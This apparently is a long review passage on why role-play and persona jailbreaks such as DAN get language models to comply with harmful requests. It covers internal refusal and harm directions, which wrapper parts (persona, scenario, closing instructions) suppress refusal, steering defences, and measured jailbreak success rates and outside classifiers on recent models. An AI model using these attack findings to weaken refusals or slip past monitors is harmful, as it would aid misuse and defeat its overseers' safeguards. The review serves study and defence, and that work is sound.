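The refusal direction doesn't account for all of a model's resistance. With the direction erased, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of test requests when the researchers left out its default system message, but only 23 per cent when they included it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different categories of refusal, such as those based on safety and those based on a model's limited abilities, have distinct directions. Yet steering a model along any of them leads to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful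 requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core that all the categories share, plus parts that shape the style of each refusal, so an attacker mainly needs to weaken the core.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Chat models refuse most harmful instructions, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions could represent harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the instruction, activations for the accepted harmful instructions were closer to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's markers, they were closer to those for instructions that the model had accepted. The refused harmless instructions showed the opposite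 pattern. Activations thus seem to reflect harm at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt.

In Llama 2, the harm and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. To check that they also have different effects, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Judging the instruction harmful calls for "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favours "No". Pushing a harmless instruction along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction led to "No", even in an example about making a bomb.

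Jailbreak prompts generally had a weak refusal signal, but in some the harm signal stayed strong. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and found that successful DAN prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. An attack that disguises the request as computer code suppressed both. An attack that has another model reword the request lowered the harm signal instead, but the signal returned when the target model was already writing its harmful reply.

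The disguised code fits mismatched generalization, since the harm hardly registers at all, while DAN fits competing objectives better.

The harm signal is harder to measure than this suggests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also measured it at the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, which token came last explained how far an instruction lay along the harm direction. If harmful requests in a test set tend to end with a full stop and harmless ones with a question mark, the measure may partly reflect punctuation. After a correction for the last token, models trained the same way still largely agreed on which prompts scored high, with an average correlation of 0.74 across 21 training recipes.

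### From the request to the reply

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* examines role-play in the most detail. The researchers, from Iowa State University and Meta, tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammar and output format. They put both versions into four wrappers, which present the request as academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or a historical case study.

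The pairs are needed because a wrapper changes the activations whatever it contains. A military briefing looks different from a plain question even if the request inside it is harmless. Subtracting the wrapped benign request from the wrapped harmful one removes most of what the two prompts share. Let b be the harmful-minus-benign difference for bare requests, and w the same difference for wrapped ones. The study's projection score is

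score = (w · b) / (b · b)

A score near 1 means the original contrast is still at about full strength, and a score near 0 means little of it is left. The researchers calculated one score over the request tokens and another over the assistant-start tokens.

The wrappers were very effective. Depending on the model and collection, refusal of harmful requests fell from between 41 and 99 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent, averaged over the four wrappers. The researchers took the requests that a model had refused when bare and compared those where the wrapper removed the refusal with those where the refusal held. These are the scores in the last quarter of the layers, for the three models that still refused some wrapped requests:

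| Collection and outcome | At the request | At the assistant-start tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| AdvBench, refusal held | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench, refusal lost | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 |
| HarmBench, refusal held | 0.76–0.85 | 0.35–0.40 |

The model's internal contrast between harmful and benign requests is about equally strong at the request itself whether or not the model goes on to refuse. At the assistant-start tokens the contrast is much weaker, especially where the model no longer refuses. Most of this weakening is a loss of size, though the contrast also changes direction. On AdvBench, where refusal was lost, the contrast kept 17 to 29 per cent of its original size at the assistant-start tokens, compared with 88 to 99 per cent at the request.

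The researchers call this safety-relay attenuation, which suggests that a message about harm weakens on its way to the reply. The measurements don't show a message being passed, and part of the pattern follows from how these models work. A token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so instructions placed after a request can affect later activations but not those at the request. The comparison between lost and held refusals is more informative because both kinds of request went through the same wrappers. Some of those groups were tiny, such as the four refusals Llama kept on AdvBench with the academic wrapper, compared with 453 it lost. But the difference persisted in all three models when the researchers used only wrappers with at least 20 held refusals.

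The result resembles what we would expect from moral disengagement, since the harm leaves a clear trace and the model answers anyway. The trace is a statistical difference between two sets of activations, and the study doesn't establish what the model uses it for, so it isn't enough to conclude that the model knows the request is wrong.

### Persona, scenario and closing instructions

The researchers also divided each wrapper into three parts and tried every combination. The persona covers the role and the assignment, the scenario introduces the request as part of a situation, and the closing instructions set the task, rules and output format. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 across both collections and all four wrappers. The two columns don't add up to 100 per cent because some replies were neither refusals nor harmful.

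| Parts present | Refused | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Separately, the three parts raise harmful compliance by about 4, 5 and 12 points. If those effects were additive, the full wrapper would reach about 36 per cent, less than half the actual figure. The persona has almost no effect alone, but adds 31 points when combined with a scenario. If the parts of a prompt depend on each other, removing any one can greatly weaken the prompt, which may help explain why single deletions reduced the AIM prompt's effectiveness so much in Yu and colleagues' tests.

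Characters may still matter. The personas in these wrappers are respectable professionals, such as an analyst or an army officer, and none is described as free of the rules. A double like DAN might have a larger effect without a scenario.

Automated judges scored the replies, and in the extended version with all four models they marked about 16 per cent of their verdicts as uncertain. Even if every uncertain verdict were wrong in the least favourable way, adding a scenario to closing instructions, or closing instructions to a scenario, would still increase harmful compliance, though the finer interactions are less certain.

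### Putting the signal back

If the weakened contrast helps cause the lost refusals, restoring it should bring them back. The researchers calculated how the contrast at the assistant-start tokens differed between bare and wrapped requests, then added that difference to the activations for wrapped harmful requests without changing the prompts. In the best settings, Llama again refused every request with each of the four wrappers. For Qwen3 on AdvBench, the effect depended heavily on the wrapper, with refusal rising by 99 points for the security exercise and 0.2 points for the military one. Removing the contrast from bare requests reduced refusals, eliminating 97 per cent of the former refusals in the most extreme case.

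These tests used the same requests to calculate the change and to measure its effect, so the best figures are probably too high. In a stricter test, the team calculated the effect of adding a scenario on one set of requests and reversed it on 258 others. Harmful compliance fell by 54 points in Llama, 72 in Gemma, 36 in Qwen2.5 and 13 in Qwen3. But most of the 258 requests had appeared in the team's earlier analyses, so this test was not fully independent either.

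The change also raised refusal of the benign counterparts, by 33 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma, so the direction seems to control refusal in general rather than refusal of harmful requests alone. These figures don't show how many useful replies were lost, because the wrapper had already spoiled many of the replies to benign requests. With the military wrapper, judges found 82 per cent of Gemma's benign replies repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before the change, and only 9 per cent useful. Afterwards Gemma refused practically all of those requests, yet 43 per cent of its replies counted as useful, since a refusal can still offer a helpful alternative.

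The researchers traced part of the scenario's effect in Llama to three attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Harmful compliance fell by 56 points when they replaced these heads' outputs with the ones the heads would have produced without the scenario. The researchers couldn't confirm their suspicion that the heads distinguish between acting out a scene and analysing it, because rewording the instruction to analyse also changed the results.

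The four main models are all small and open, and all the requests are in English. In the data behind the projection scores, the bare prompts for Llama and both Qwen models included a short system message that the wrapped prompts lacked, so some of the change could come from its absence. But Gemma showed the same pattern, and its template has no system message. The tests of the separate parts kept the system message constant. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode made little difference to the full wrappers' effect, lowering harmful compliance on AdvBench from 97 to 92 per cent. No one independently checked a representative sample of the judges' verdicts by hand.

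### The Assistant Axis

The safety-relay study follows the request and says little about the character who answers it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, started with the character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, five system prompts and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies, and another model judged whether the target had really taken on the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the words of the successful replies to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's normal replies, and defined

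Assistant Axis = mean(normal replies) − mean(role vectors)

This subtraction would give a direction even if the Assistant had no special place among the roles, so the researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most. It was similar to the Assistant Axis, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and sea monsters at the other. The roles fell in much the same order in all three models, and the normal Assistant was close to one end.

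Part of the axis seems to exist before chat training. When the researchers pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed the sentence "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that later training refines a character already learned from human text.

Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 jailbreak prompts drawn from Shah and colleagues' work, each combining a persona with a harmful question. Between 65 and 88 per cent of the replies were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the models received the question alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end made harmful replies much rarer. The models seldom refused outright and more often gave a harmless answer on the same subject. For example, a model playing an eco-extremist, when asked how to disrupt polluting businesses,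 would recommend a boycott instead of sabotage.

A model can move far along the axis without becoming harmful. In another test, Qwen first answered an innocuous question in one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful one. The further its first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often it answered the harmful question, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So leaving the Assistant's usual region makes harmful behaviour possible, and the character's description strongly influences whether it happens.

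The axis cannot distinguish an angel from a demon, but other measurements may. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies an internal feature that makes a model talk like a comically evil character when researchers amplify it. Among the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, the feature responds most to persona jailbreaks. When a persona jailbreak is paired with a jailbreak of another kind, the feature responds more strongly to the persona jailbreak 93 per cent of the time. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that successful persona jailbreaks also raise activity along an "evil" direction, while direct malicious requests that fail do not. This evidence is weaker because the models had been fine-tuned to be evil. The study also compares harmful replies with failed attempts, so the direction may partly reflect the harmful content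 of the replies rather than what led the model to produce them.

### How ordinary questions bring the Assistant back

Lu and colleagues also followed a longer conversation in which a user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Qwen's replies started far from the Assistant end and gave unethical information. When the user asked about the broker's background, which required an invented life story, the replies moved further away. When the user asked how a hobby trader should do research, the replies moved back. After several such explanations, Qwen returned to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request, about a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs.

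In thousands of simulated conversations, coding questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the models near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's own nature drew them away. The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply would fall, but it was a poor predictor of how far the model would move from its previous position. An adopted persona therefore seems to need continual support from the conversation, which may be why CNBC found DAN giving way to the ordinary assistant after a few questions. The persona has no time to fade when a jailbreak gets everything the user wants in one reply.

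### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues turned the axis into a defence called activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a chosen minimum, the method replaces each activation a with

a + v × max(τ − a · v, 0)

Activations already close enough to the Assistant end stay the same, and the rest are moved up to the minimum, τ. The researchers set τ at roughly the average for normal Assistant replies and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

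The best settings reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. If 65 to 88 per cent of replies were harmful before, about 26 to 35 per cent would still be harmful after that reduction. The researchers chose the settings by their results on these same tests, so performance on new prompts might be somewhat worse.

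None of the four ability tests measures how well a model plays a part. The capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but it refused the user's requests or steered them towards ethical alternatives. The cap might also make a model worse at helping a novelist write a convincing murderer, which a mathematics test would not show. The method requires access to the model's activations, so a business that rents a model from another company cannot use it. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models in a reasoning mode.

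The cap needs recalibrating for other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. The Spanish axis had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the English one, while the Swahili axis had a similarity of only 0.38. In all 30 non-English languages, the model's normal state lay below the minimum set for English, so the cap would alter even ordinary replies.

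Yoo and colleagues also tested steering in nine languages against translated versions of AIM, one of the best-known persona jailbreaks. Pushing the model towards the Assistant cut clearly harmful assistance from 51 to 23 per cent, and pushing it away raised it to 58. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one changed the results by only about two points.

### One character at a time

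Apart from DAN, the jailbreaks in these experiments mostly give the model a single character to play. None of the studies isolates what happens when the model voices two contrasting roles in one reply. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compares Gemma 3 4B as itself, as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and as the author of a story. It uses a tool that splits activations into many features, and checks its main findings on Llama 3.1 8B.

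The personas kept much of the Assistant. Features for its typical habits, such as offering help and reassurance, were active in 82 per cent of its normal replies on average and 57 per cent of the personas' replies, but in almost none of the stories. A feature for immersion in a character was active in 4 per cent of normal replies, in 45 to 100 per cent of the personas' replies, depending on the persona, and in every story. When the researchers suppressed it, the model sounded like an assistant trying to play someone.

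This could matter for the difference between DAN and a scripted dialogue. A double who answers the user directly may resemble a persona that retains part of the Assistant, whereas two characters in a script may be more like people in a story. If the Assistant's reluctance to do harm depends on features that stories lack, a script might weaken it more than DAN does. But the experiment used emotional messages instead of harmful requests, and Danilov and colleagues didn't measure refusal.

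Existing measurements would also need changing to test a two-version framing. The assistant-start tokens come only once, before the first character speaks, so a strong refusal signal there might affect only the ordinary assistant's answer in a DAN reply with two slots. Chua and colleagues' finding that refusal signals return during DAN replies is ambiguous too, because an early signal might come from the ordinary assistant's refusal if the prompt asked for both answers. To separate the two characters, researchers would have to repeat the measurement at the double's name, just before its first word.

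## How often these prompts work on recent models

By late 2026, jailbreak prompts with fixed wording, including role-play, rarely worked on the best-defended models. Some other flagship models still answered most harmful requests placed in a well-chosen prompt. Attacks that generate a new prompt for each request sometimes succeeded even on the strongest models. The large recent tests cover broader groups of attacks, or single prompts that combine personas with other techniques, so none gives a rate for two-version framings alone.

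### Known techniques in combination

The research non-profit FAR.AI ran one of the broadest comparisons in June and July 2026. Its report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some can be used alone to make a harmful request, while others add something to the request, such as a persona or an encoding. The techniques can be combined into more than 100 million prompts. The team tested 1,000 of these chosen at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

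The 360 harmful requests included 72 from each of five fields: chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, explosive threats, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical details with little legitimate use and gave no reason, while the other half made the harmful purpose clear. To save money, the team first tried each prompt on eight requests per field, and dropped it for that model and field if fewer than four succeeded. They tried the remaining prompts on 24 new requests, and then tried those that succeeded on at least half of them on all 72. A prompt that succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that field.

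| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random prompts | Among the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert's advantage is larger in percentages than in these counts, because the expert wrote half as many prompts. About 6 per cent of the random prompts were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one field, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2 and 46 per cent. The expert hadn't tuned the prompts to any one model, so an attacker who did might do better.

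The price of finding a jailbreak is harder to estimate for models on which no prompt worked. If q is the share of random prompts that work on a model, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when q is about 0.003. A model on which more than 3 in 1,000 prompts work would therefore be unlikely to show no successes. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate that someone searching at random with their tools would need to spend over $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The figure doesn't apply to other methods. The team deliberately left out attacks that adjust a prompt to the target's replies, which can work better on well-defended models but cost more to run.

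The low prices also depend on how they are calculated. The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the average amount spent per universal jailbreak found. A more elaborate estimate, for an attacker who screens prompts cheaply and stops at the first confirmed success, gives $102 to $206 per field for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI (2026) writes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field, but in biology that attack can't have met the team's own standard of reliability.

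### One prompt on 23 models

An independent researcher tried one universal jailbreak on 23 models from seven providers. The researcher has not published the prompt, which combines separate personas, a claim to be producing synthetic data, and other well-known techniques. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Another model scored the replies for specificity and helpfulness, and only those with the highest possible score counted as successes.

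The prompt succeeded 84 to 100 per cent of the time on the nine most vulnerable models, which included Llama 4 Maverick, several DeepSeek models and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It never succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 5, although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered all 179 requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 34 per cent of requests with little reasoning and 25 per cent with more.

The prompt worked on Grok 4.5 once in 179 attempts with reasoning on, producing a harmful answer that broke off midway, and never with reasoning at the minimum. Yet Grok 4.5 was the easiest of the four models to break in FAR.AI's test, so a model's resistance to one prompt is poor evidence about its resistance to others. The researcher had been reporting the prompt to developers since September 2025 and suspects that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, may have taken action against it, but nobody has confirmed this.

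The scores measure how complete and specific an answer is, but not whether it is correct. An expert biologist who reviewed some of Gemini's and Grok's answers found that their technical instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically flawed, but contained extensive, actionable detail on high-risk subjects. Many successful jailbreaks therefore probably have some practical value, but the rates don't show how many would help someone carry out an attack.

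### When the model reasons first

The same researcher ran most of the models twice, once with reasoning off or at the minimum and once with it set high. These are the success rates for some of them:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
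| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |

Reasoning mode adds text between the prompt and the reply, and its effect depends on what that text contains. If t stands for the model's thinking, the probability of a reply is

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(y | x, t)

Reasoning makes a refusal more likely only if the model's reasoning tends to lead to one. Kimi K3 wrote that the prompt was a jailbreak attempt in at least 86 per cent of its reasoning traces. Kimi K2.5 usually refused after reasoning, but in the 42 cases where it complied, its reasoning was about two and a half times as long and sometimes argued that the information was already public. Summaries of Gemini 2.5's reasoning suggest that it accepted the task from the start and used the extra text to plan a more detailed answer. The private thoughts in Red-Eval may have had a similar effect.

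Gemini 2.5 Flash's rise from 164 to 177 successes may reflect fuller answers rather than fewer refusals, because only a top score counted as a success. Fuller answers would still help someone looking for usable instructions.

Some of the protection may also come from outside the model. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the service blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts at minimal reasoning and all 179 at high reasoning. On Gemini 3.5 Flash, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 16 to 3 per cent in reasoning mode, where most replies were under 40 tokens long. The researcher suspects that both companies run a monitor that reads the reasoning and can stop the answer. If so, reasoning helps partly by giving the monitor more text to check, and the same model might be less safe without the monitor.

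Timm and colleagues also expect more reasoning to make models harder to jailbreak in general. They ran most of their targets at or near the highest reasoning settings, but first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium one. The 23-model results support this expectation for most recent models, but they are weak evidence about role-play as a whole because they come from a single prompt, run once per setting. In the safety-relay study, turning on reasoning in Qwen3 made only a small difference to four other role-play wrappers.

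### Fixed templates and tailored attacks

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares fixed prompts with ones that an attacker model writes for each request. Franco started with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and later added Fable 5.1. The study's 7,826 requests range from weapons and malware to insults, misinformation and copyright infringement, so many are much less dangerous than FAR.AI's.

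The fixed attacks used six templates, including one in the style of DAN. In the persuasion attack, a model reworded the request once, using tactics such as appeals to authority, hypothetical scenarios and role-play. A third attack repeatedly rewrote a prompt in response to the target's refusals. The last tried several versions at once and developed only the promising ones.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
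|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Search through several versions | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco ran the repeated rewriting on only about half of the requests, so its rates are less comparable with the others. Each use of a fixed template counts as one attempt, but so does a whole search, which can send many prompts. Converting the first row to a rate per request makes the comparison fairer. The templates had 80 successes on Opus 4.8, so they succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or about 1 per cent. By this measure, the search still did at least eight times as well as the templates, but not the fifty times that the table seems to show.

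Much of the advantage may come from tailoring the prompt to the request rather than from learning from refusals. About half of the successful searches on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 needed only the first step. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did almost as well as the full search. This matters for role-play because an attacker model can invent a character for a particular request as easily as any other pretext.

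The higher rates for Fable 5.1 suggest that a newer model can be easier to persuade than its predecessor. However, Franco used a newer attacker model on Fable 5.1 than on the other two models, which could account for some of the increase. A stronger attacker should have helped in every category, though, and Fable 5.1 resisted the search better than Fable 5 on requests involving child safety. Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size.

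Franco calls these models "reliably breakable", but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. The two findings are compatible. An attacker model that succeeds on one request in twenty will get many harmful replies from thousands of requests. At that rate, someone who needs answers to a series of questions about one weapon would usually fail. FAR.AI's standard is closer to the second case because it requires one prompt to work on most requests in a field.

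Skilled people have done better than either set of automated attacks. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies about tests carried out with leading developers, reports that the testers found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model they examined, though newer safeguards required much more effort. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with the problem and restored access on 1 July, about two weeks before FAR.AI tested the model.

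### The newest models

Google and OpenAI have released new flagships since FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets harmful help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests and uses attacks from them in its tests. The two categories gave these rates for three models from November 2026:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
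|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even the low rates matter if an attacker can keep trying. Over 50 independent attempts, a 2.9 per cent chance of success per attempt becomes a 77 per cent chance of at least one success, and a 6.2 per cent chance becomes 96 per cent. These figures are probably too high for an attacker with one particular request, because an average can combine a few prompts that usually work with many that never work, however often they are repeated.

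Gray Swan also held a contest in November in which people attacked 24 models. The success rate ranged from 0.3 per cent of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants chose their own methods, so the rates reflect those choices as well as the models' defences.

OpenAI's own testing found that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as saying it responded by adjusting where both models refuse high-risk requests, and comments that this only partly solved the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates fixed jailbreaks separately from those that take several turns, which makes sense because the two kinds performed so differently in Franco's tests.

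Rankings of models go out of date quickly. *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from the security company F5, reported that Fable 5 had entered F5's security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* has since listed Grok 4.7 in third place and Fable 5.1 in seventh. FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5 may therefore be a poor guide to SpaceXAI's newer models. Neither FAR.AI nor Franco tested Claude Fable 5.2, and Fable 5.1's lower ranking is a good reason not to assume that Fable 5.2 resists attacks as well as Fable 5 did.

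### How judges change the results

In Franco's study, a scoring model first flagged replies that seemed harmful, and five models from different companies then judged them. A reply counted as a success only if at least four of the five labelled it harmful. The judges differed widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro labelled 66.5 per cent of the flagged replies harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled only 20 per cent.

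The number of votes required can even change which model looks weakest. These rates combine the persuasion attack and the search:

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one vote is enough and a lower rate when four are needed. The panel could only reject replies that the first model had flagged, so it couldn't add successes that the first model had missed.

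Judges also need to read the whole reply, because a judge that reads only the opening words would record some successful jailbreaks as failures. Franco found that about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker wanted. One reply condemned emotional abuse before listing manipulation tactics as things to recognise. A DAN-style prompt with two answer slots sets up this order.

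Timm and colleagues scored replies automatically for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content, and counted a reply as a successful jailbreak only if it passed on all three. Compared with human labels for 600 replies, this method wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the harmless replies and missed 23.6 per cent of the successful jailbreaks.

A prompt must reach 75 per cent to count as universal, so missing that many successes can change the result. If a prompt worked on 90 per cent of requests and the judge missed successes at the average rate, its measured rate would be about 69 per cent, and it would not count. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore be too low. There is less reason to suspect an undercount for the stronger models. The human check included 100 replies each from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and it found no successful jailbreaks among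 them after a second review of the disputed cases.

A success rate can also include requests that a model would have answered without a jailbreak, which inflated some figures considerably in the 2023 tests. Timm and colleagues checked for this by sending each request ten times without a jailbreak and counting it as answered if any reply was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol one each, and Fable 5 none. Nearly all of the successes were therefore due to the jailbreaks.

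In the 23-model test, Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests when they were sent on their own, often describing the information as public knowledge, but none when they were inside the jailbreak. Jailbreak rates alone would not show that the wrapper made this model less likely to answer, because a model could score zero either by refusing the subject or by recognising the wrapper.

### Safeguards outside the model

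All of these tests accessed at least the commercial models through online services, which can block a request before the model answers. In FAR.AI's test without jailbreaks, Fable 5's service blocked every request. The team's results therefore show that Fable 5 is well protected as a product, but they can't show how well the model would resist these prompts without that protection.

GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked most bare requests about biology and cyberattacks but relatively few in the other fields. The services for Gemini and Grok also blocked most of the biology requests, and biology was the only field in which the random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. This suggests that the safeguards outside the models helped, though the companies may also have trained the models more carefully in biology.

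SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) separates the two kinds of protection more directly. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying weights but different safeguards. In a test about evading screening, an early version with OpenAI's outside biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests, while all the versions with full production safeguards refused every one. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Someone testing only the finished product would have seen every request refused both before and after the update.

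Blocked or missing replies also affect comparisons between models. In Franco's persuasion and search tests, Opus 4.8 replied to 91 per cent of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76 per cent and Fable 5 to 56 per cent. Among attempts that received a reply, the search succeeded about 10 per cent of the time on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12 per cent on Fable 5.1. Counting only these attempts removes most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 in the search. Success rates for the persuasion attack still differ widely, at 3.1 per cent for Opus 4.8, 0.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 9.5 per cent for Fable 5.1.

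Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in their resistance to persuasion. That may be right, but each model answered a different set of prompts. If Fable 5's missing replies were mostly to the crudest prompts, the prompts it did answer would be harder to recognise as attacks, and comparing attack success rates on answered prompts would make it look weaker than it is. A missing reply is also as useless as a refusal to someone trying to misuse the service.

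### How much concerns two-role prompts

FAR.AI's collection of techniques includes role-play scenarios, which can contain a request, and personas, which can be added to one. The public report redacts the techniques' names in its results, so it doesn't show whether either kind helped. Timm and colleagues calculated each technique's effect by comparing the success rates of random prompts with and without it. Some techniques helped on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, others helped mainly on one model or in certain fields, and a few had no effect or made success less likely. Governments, developers and established researchers can request the unredacted report, which may show how personas affected success. However, a rate for personas in general would combine single characters with pairs of opposed ones.

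The researcher who tested 23 models also removed six components of the prompt one at a time on some of those models, with reasoning off or minimal. Removing one component cut the success rate by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while removing another made almost no difference on any model. The researcher withheld the components' names as a precaution, so it is unclear how much the separate personas contribute. Each removal also shortened the prompt, which may itself have affected the success rate.

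Franco's DAN-style template comes closest to a direct test. Franco reports only a combined success rate for the six templates, but each was tried once on every request. Even if the DAN-style template produced all the confirmed successes, it worked on only 1 per cent of requests with Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent with Fable 5. This is strong evidence that the template rarely works on these two models, although the first scoring model may have missed some successes. The result is much weaker evidence about newly written two-version prompts, since developers have had years to train against DAN and its imitators.

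The evidence for simulated exchanges is slightly better. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues transferred ready-made dialogues between models, and these often worked on GPT-5, but they didn't test whether having two speakers was the reason. No study here measures how adding a second, contrasting voice to an otherwise identical prompt affects a current flagship model.

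## Defences and what they cost

A developer can train a model to refuse more reliably, add instructions to its prompt, or have something else check its replies before the user sees them. Any of these might stop the careless clerk from reading out the discount code, but they might also block a comic scene that doesn't reveal the code. They all take computing time.

The five training projects discussed here that report results on DAN prompts all train open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and draw on Shen and colleagues' collection. That collection includes prompts with a single unrestricted character and prompts with a pair, such as those in the "Opposite" family, but each paper gives one success rate for its whole selection. These tests therefore measure how well a defence resists old persona jailbreaks in general, but not how well it works when a model has to answer in two contrasting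 voices.

### Training one model to attack and defend

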